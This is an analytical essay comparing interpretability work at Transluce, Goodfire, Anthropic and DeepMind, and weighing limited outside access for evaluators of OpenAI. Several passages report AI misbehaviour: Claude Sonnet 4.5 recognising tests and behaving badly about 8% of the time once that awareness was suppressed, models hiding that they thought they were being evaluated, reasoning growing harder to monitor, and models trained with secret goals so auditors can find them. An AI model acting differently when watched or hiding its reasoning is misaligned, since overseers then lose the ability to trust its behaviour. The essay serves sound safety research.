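Goodfire's job is closer to consulting than to auditing. OpenAI's researchers are meant to use the findings to make its models safer, which could be very valuable, but the public may learn only part of what Goodfire discovers. Mowshowitz writes that it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Whether OpenAI pays is left unstated, which matters because projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can cost a customer more than a million dollars, and a fee of that size would give Goodfire a reason to please OpenAI.

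Transluce avoids this problem by working for free, so its donors bear the cost. Sending three researchers for six weeks would cost about $150,000 in pay and benefits. That sum is small, and a fee from OpenAI would make the report less credible, though donors might reasonably object to subsidising such a rich company.

These pilots are unlikely to give the public much independent interpretability evidence about OpenAI's models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the models' internals but report mainly to OpenAI. Transluce will report to the public, but apparently only on the models' behaviour and written reasoning.

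### How the restrictions could change a report

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "non-public information", which covers most of what embedded staff will see. If Transluce found that an internal test misses a common kind of deception, it might be able to publish that conclusion but not the test questions that prove it, so readers would have to trust Transluce. Transluce can say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo has negotiated an additional protection that bars OpenAI from asking it to remove something simply because the finding is unfavourable.

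The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could mislead readers more. Suppose a released model deceives users in 1% of tests and a newer, internal model does so in 8%. Transluce could publish the first number but not the second, and readers might conclude that the problem is rare. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding the abilities of unreleased products, but it could protect that interest almost as well by letting Transluce publish the results once OpenAI releases the model or stops using it.

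Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can also take disputes to the committee. The committee is a better recipient than the managers who built the model, but it is not fully separate from the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of OpenAI's governance, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

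OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce further access, and Transluce has promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI may also screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but Transluce has not promised to disclose when OpenAI rejects someone, so outsiders might not find out. Transluce could fix this by reporting how many people OpenAI turned down, without naming them.

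### Whether limited access is worth having

Altman promised "employee-like access", but the pilots fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx considers these conversations important because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed. None of the four assessors can read staff Slack messages.

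Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is likely to deter some employees with concerns, because they would know that OpenAI would hear about the approach. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

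Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak argued that auditors need the same access as employees and should not be "hired to do a specific job". Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI but also first-hand experience, having been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The assessors largely agree that their access falls short. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo considers its access too limited for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". METR's assessment is also confined to a single training run, although METR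 can set its own priorities within that run.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The point about standards is weak, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier. Those conditions are only a proposal, but OpenAI could have said which it accepted.

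The better defence of limited access is that it still reveals things outsiders could not otherwise learn. For example, they cannot discover that one of OpenAI's private tests is badly designed without seeing it. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots are happening, since OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but he still holds Altman to the stronger promise.

Limited access could do harm if people mistake it for full access. OpenAI selects the tests that Transluce will review, so a favourable report would be little evidence about the rest, but headlines might still say that outsiders had approved OpenAI's safety testing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits publicly an essential part of Apollo's agreement. Transluce has a similar right to explain its access and any redactions. If both organizations explain the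 limits prominently, the pilots are probably much better than nothing. Explanations in an appendix would help far less, because few readers would see them.

### OpenAI's attempt to buy Goodfire

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The Information reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 about either an acquisition or a partnership, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The talks ended without a sale. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal.

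Turning down OpenAI's bid is some evidence that Goodfire's leaders want to remain independent, but they might also have refused because they expected a higher price later. OpenAI could bid again, and Goodfire now has to do good work for OpenAI while deciding how much criticism to publish. A founder who owned 10% of Goodfire would gain $500 million from a $5 billion sale, and so would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

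If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, rival AI developers would probably have stopped sharing unreleased models with it. Prima Mente, which gave Goodfire a model and patient data for the Alzheimer's project, competes less directly with OpenAI and might have stayed. But OpenAI could have moved all of Goodfire's researchers onto its own models and closed Silico. Customers who had built their training around Silico would then have needed a replacement. Until their contracts ended, they would have had some protection, because a buyer normally takes on the company's obligations.

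If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Anthropic might have had to sell its Goodfire shares to its main rival. Venture agreements commonly let a majority of investors force the others to join a sale, so a small shareholder usually cannot block one. The papers, code and autoencoders that Goodfire had already released would have remained public, but its future research might have stayed inside OpenAI. The public would also have lost an outside company that can examine OpenAI's models.

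### Why a charity cannot be bought in the same way

Transluce has no shares, so a buyer could not take it over by buying them. Its directors could sell an asset such as Docent, but they would have to get a fair price and keep the proceeds in the charity. State attorneys general supervise charities' assets and can challenge a deal that transfers them for less than a fair price.

These rules make a takeover much harder, but they do not permanently separate a charity's work from business. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let it restructure and prepare to sell shares to the public. The agreement left the nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation with outside investors. Attorneys general had no such role in the talks over Goodfire, whose board and shareholders could have agreed to a sale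 themselves, subject to any competition review.

Charity law also doesn't stop a developer from hiring Transluce's staff. A developer could double everyone's pay for about $14 million a year, which is tiny compared with $5 billion. Some staff would probably refuse, since several had already left frontier developers to join Transluce. If most accepted, the charity would keep its code, remaining money and independence policy, but would have to rebuild the team before it could assess anyone.

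## Whether nonprofit research keeps pace: a comparison of results

Goodfire and Transluce have both studied whether individual neurons are enough to explain a model. Transluce published at least ten months before Goodfire, which then tested the idea on much larger models. Transluce and Anthropic worked on turning activations into ordinary language at about the same time, but Anthropic could try its method on a model it had not yet released.

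### Transluce's test of neurons

By 2023, much of the field had given up on explaining language models one neuron at a time. Cammarata cites two discouraging results from that year. Researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Goodfire called them the most successful tools of their kind so far.

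In 2025, Transluce argued that neurons had not had a fair test. Arora and colleagues used a simple piece of grammar to compare them with sparse autoencoders. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons, called a circuit, that would preserve this preference in Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They ran pairs of sentences through the model that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.
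2. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly it affects the choice of verb.
3. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and fixed all the others at their average activation.
4. They measured how much of the preference for the right verb survived in 40 new pairs for each of four sentence types.

They called the surviving share faithfulness:

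faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

Here m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The researchers measured it with all neurons working normally, with only the circuit working normally, and with every neuron held fixed. Suppose the intact model prefers "are" by 5 points, the circuit alone prefers it by 4.8, and the model prefers it by 1 when every neuron is held fixed. Faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, holding only the circuit's neurons fixed. If the model still prefers the right verb, other neurons can do the same job and the circuit is incomplete.

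About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were about as small, so the extra training that the autoencoder required had no benefit on this task.

Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. Researchers had measured them after the model mixed their activations together, and measuring them before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The usual way of estimating a neuron's effect was also noisy. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats the model as a simpler, linear system around each input and needs one backward pass through the network instead of the ten they used for the older method.

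Arora and colleagues also repeated an Anthropic study that traced the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as working out that Dallas is in Texas before naming the state's capital. Anthropic's researchers had traced these steps by training a substitute for parts of the network. Arora and colleagues instead found small groups of Llama's own neurons that handled individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. A nonprofit thus obtained a result similar to a frontier developer's on a model that anyone can download, without training anything new.

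The near-perfect scores overstate how much the 200 neurons explain. The model's attention layers, which move information between words, kept working normally throughout the test, so the circuit doesn't explain what they contribute. The task, choosing between two verbs, is also a tiny part of what a language model does. The comparison depends on the quality of the public autoencoders that Transluce used, though further tests on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with a different set of autoencoders, supported the same conclusion.

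### Goodfire's larger studies

Cammarata's October 2026 essay makes a much broader claim, that neural networks are already made of understandable parts. Its main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with design improvements that later became common, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

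Cammarata then trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. If models pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated concepts. According to Cammarata, they covered broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for that model, but a language model has to represent far more than an image classifier does.

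The essay's evidence on language models is more tentative. It includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audit counted a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately. About 90% of the cases had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks many odd combinations arise as a neuron's function expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

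The change from 1.7% to 90% is not a reliable measure of three years of progress, because the two studies used different models, tools and definitions of an interpretable neuron. Cammarata also says the exact number depends on where one sets the thresholds.

In the companion study, Tigges and colleagues address narrower questions whose answers are easier to check. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, processed text. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that is like choosing among 7.8 equally likely words instead of 7.4.

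The damage is small on average but could still be serious in rare cases. If all of it fell on 1% of the words, the model would give the right word about 1/330 of its original probability in those places. Safety researchers often care about such rare cases, so they would want to know how the damage was distributed as well as the average.

| | Arora and colleagues | Tigges and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
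| Organization | Transluce | Goodfire |
| Main model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| What they took away | All but about 200 neurons | The weakest 92.2% of activations |
| What the model still had to do | Choose between two verbs | Predict text in general |
| Baseline | Sparse autoencoders | The intact model |

Transluce removed a larger share of the neurons, over 99.9%, but this does not make its result stronger, because a single task needs few neurons, while general text needs different ones from word to word. Transluce's study gives better evidence on whether neurons can replace autoencoders, because it compared the two directly, while Goodfire's gives more evidence about the model as a whole.

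Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions capture what neurons do. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. Another model then used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy, but the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text. That makes the task fairly easy for a neuron that responds to Colorado, since most random passages have nothing to do with the state.

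A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with guesses based on the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. The descriptions were also used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Together, these tests are decent evidence that the descriptions capture the neurons' strongest activations, but they provide much less evidence about the weak ones.

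Goodfire's choice of model may have helped. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back*, an academic study of such models, suggests that this sparsity pushes neurons towards a single meaning. Cammarata found mixture-of-experts and ordinary models roughly similar, and reported comparable results for models with trillions of parameters. But a careful comparison would need matched models of both kinds.

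### How other researchers reacted

Chris Potts of Stanford, who had dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, also said that it does not make the underlying problems any easier. However, Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by listing cases where it improved AI systems. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

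Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. That could be true even if 90% of the model's neurons have clear labels, just as a reader can look up every word in a physics textbook and still not follow the argument. Explaining a model's answer also requires knowing how thousands of neurons combine, which the labels don't show.

Cammarata accepts part of this criticism. He said that some readers had taken the claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect neurons to be enough either, and expects researchers to need other tools for attention and for the activations that pass between layers, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

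In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and argues that interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly, so researchers should test neuron descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has never seen. As a baseline, the post proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. This seems right, and Goodfire could run the test on its existing descriptions.

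Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows program have since found further support for studying neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. In about 1% or less of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent related concepts. Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire, but its own researchers helped make the case against neurons in 2023, so the Fellows' finding is not just favouritism.

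In their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined whether neurons are useful. They found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Neurons therefore look most promising where nobody has labelled examples, and a developer that already has a good classifier gains little by switching.

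### Turning activations into text

Researchers outside the companies helped start this line of work too, though Google was an early contributor. In January 2024, researchers at Google and Tel Aviv University published Patchscopes, which inserts a model's activations into a new prompt and prompts the model to explain them. That December, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley published LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. Steinhardt had launched Transluce two months earlier.

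Transluce followed in December 2025 with Predictive Concept Decoders, which answer questions about a model from a short list of concepts. Readers can check this list to help trace a wrong answer, which must come either from the list or from how the decoder used it.

Anthropic's publication list for the same month includes Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. They build on LatentQA with a wider range of training tasks. Neither organization clearly published first, and both drew on the Berkeley work. Goodfire does not seem to have published a similar general-purpose method, so Anthropic is the better comparison.

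Anthropic's next method went further. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, V, reads a list of activations h and writes a description. The second copy, R, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers:

h → V(h), a description in words → R(V(h)) ≈ h

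Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the first copy has to put useful information into its description. Nobody has to write example explanations. On three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. For instance, they revealed what a model had inferred about a user's gender or occupation.

This training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that readers cannot trace which part of an activation produced a statement, and that the model writing the description may describe thoughts that were not there. This is a serious problem for an overseer, because an invented account of deception would read much like a real one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. Transluce's short list of concepts is easier to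 trace, but it is unclear whether this makes its answers more accurate, because no public study seems to have compared the two methods on the same test.

The organizations differed more in how they could use their methods. Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders to Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some tests, the autoencoders' descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being evaluated, though it did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with these tools did better than agents without them at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

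Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and published the method in May, so it had been using the method for at least three months before outsiders could read about it. Publication dates therefore make outsiders look more up to date than they are, because a developer can use a method privately before publishing it, while Transluce usually has reason to publish once a method works.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic has since built production monitors on tools of this kind, though its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Outsiders share some of the benefit because Anthropic released its training code and trained versions for popular open-weight models.

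### What the developers' teams are working on

Anthropic's team used to focus on fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, Lindsey writes, it has shifted towards work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people can learn less from reading models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

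If this continues, transcript tools such as Docent will miss more, and access to activations will become more important. That would hurt outside organizations most, because developers rarely give them such access to closed models.

Google DeepMind's team changed direction earlier. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues argued that interpretability researchers should choose important safety problems where they have a comparative advantage, even if the result does not look like traditional interpretability. The relevant skills include working with activations, explaining one strange behaviour in depth and finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

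Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, the model's rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%, but it had also become better at noticing that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations linked to this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Ordinary training on examples might not have solved the problem, because it is hard to write a test that a capable model cannot recognise.

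The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which cost almost nothing to produce. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. An outside group could therefore have afforded the experiment, but it would have needed access to Sonnet 4.5's internals.

The team also recommends testing research on a concrete task as early as possible. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as how accurately they reproduced activations, but later concluded that it had learned little from this about whether they were useful. It learned more from trying to use them. For example, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

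A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues objected that such reasoning steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Both can be right about different projects, so the field has reason to have organizations with different aims. If the developers' teams concentrate on the next 18 months, others have to do the more speculative work.

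Cammarata spent many months looking at neurons at Goodfire before publishing a hypothesis that had no obvious customer. Investors paid for this work, though donors might seem the more natural funders. Transluce, meanwhile, was doing more work on behaviour. A company with plenty of money and tolerant managers can support research driven by curiosity, at least until its investors want more sales.

### What outsiders can still do first

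Outsiders can challenge assumptions that apply to models in general. Transluce suspected that earlier researchers had used the wrong baseline, and it needed only a small open-weight model to test this in its neuron study. A developer's team could have done the study just as easily, but early access to the newest model would not have helped.

They can also improve methods that developers then adopt. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that includes a correction from the R-lens, a method posted on LessWrong. The correction uses layerwise relevance propagation, the family of techniques behind Transluce's neuron scores. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code and an online demonstration for an open-weight Qwen model, so anyone can use the new lens.

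Researchers without access to a misbehaving frontier model can train a smaller open-weight model to have a secret goal, then ask colleagues who do not know the goal to find it. Because the researchers know the goal, they can check whether the methods used to look for it gave the right answer. However, a goal added in a short burst of training may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. A method that works on such models is promising, but it still has to be tested on a misbehaving frontier model.

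Outsiders find it much harder to be first to explain behaviour that appears only in the newest closed models. Developers do not publish the designs of those models, so outsiders may not know whether their methods will transfer. Transluce faces the same difficulty with its planned overseer, which it wants to train on a large collection of experiments on one particular model. Some of these experiments read activations or retrain the model, so Transluce could build a complete overseer for a closed model only if the developer allowed those experiments.

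### Three meanings of keeping pace

Transluce has kept pace well if that means having good ideas early. In about December 2025, Nanda commented on Transluce's fundraising appeal that the organization had "a knack for identifying and working on important problems early". Nanda's examples included the neuron circuits and the concept decoders. Nanda works for a developer with its own interpretability team, so the comment is better evidence than Transluce's description of itself, even though it appeared on a fundraising page. Nanda's opinion of Transluce may also help explain why Cammarata's essay did not greatly surprise Nanda ten months later.

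Transluce was early to study neurons, but not first. Cammarata was studying neurons in image models with Chris Olah in 2019, and Tigges and colleagues cite several researchers, including some at Transluce, who kept working on neurons while most of the field was using autoencoders. Transluce contributed a careful comparison that made the case for studying neurons hard to ignore. There is no public evidence that Goodfire would have done its neuron research later, or differently, without that comparison.

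Keeping pace could also mean applying an idea to the largest models. Goodfire is ahead on neurons by this measure. Its main study used a model about four times as large as the largest in Transluce's paper, and Cammarata reports early results from far larger ones. Money may explain some of this difference, but an initial look at the internals of a very large open-weight model costs only a few thousand dollars. Transluce's one interpretability report of 2026 also applied activation-to-text methods to models with a trillion parameters, so it could probably have run a larger neuron study. Both organizations are well behind Anthropic and Google DeepMind on closed models, and would be even with bigger budgets.

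The last meaning is getting people to use the results, and the developers have a large lead here. Anthropic has used activation-to-text methods in the safety audit for a release decision and in continuous monitoring. No comparable use of Transluce's concept decoders is public. Other researchers do use its neuron descriptions, which is a success, but a download is weaker evidence of adoption than a monitor that a company relies on every day. Docent has more users than any of Transluce's interpretability tools, but it does not study activations.

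Goodfire's neuron research has little known practical use yet either. The Information reported Sam Altman's interest in it, but that does not show that the research has made any model safer. The clearest practical results so far are Shone and Dunlap's, which come from Anthropic's program.

Anthropic's lead in use is partly due to its own need for the tools. Its interpretability researchers work for the company that trains Claude, so they can learn about a problem and try a fix within days. A nonprofit has to persuade a developer to adopt its method and may never hear if the developer does, so some of Transluce's influence is probably invisible.

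### What two organizations cannot show

These comparisons are weak evidence about nonprofits and venture-backed companies in general. Even if the source of funding made no difference to research quality, the nonprofit would do better in about half of such pairs. Transluce also had prominent founders and raised nearly $7 million in its first year, and a typical new nonprofit has neither advantage. People also seldom write about nonprofits that achieve little.

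It is unclear how much the funding contributed to each result. The two lead researchers on Transluce's neuron paper were also affiliated with Stanford, so the university shared in the work. Cammarata developed much of the relevant expertise at OpenAI. If Transluce had hired Cammarata and Goodfire had hired Arora, the same evidence might have favored the other type of funding.

The result also depends on which problems are compared. Goodfire would look much stronger on methods for breaking up a model's parameters or for using activations in training, where Transluce has published little, while Transluce would look stronger on automated tests of behaviour. Comparing only the problems on which both have published is fairer, but it leaves out most of what each does.

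A better study would cover every nonprofit, company and university group that published interpretability research in, say, 2024 and 2025, including those that have since closed. Reviewers could judge each paper's quality without knowing which organization produced it, and developers could say which methods they had adopted. The study would also need each group's budget and number of interpretability researchers, but Goodfire publishes neither figure, and Transluce does not separate its interpretability spending from the rest.
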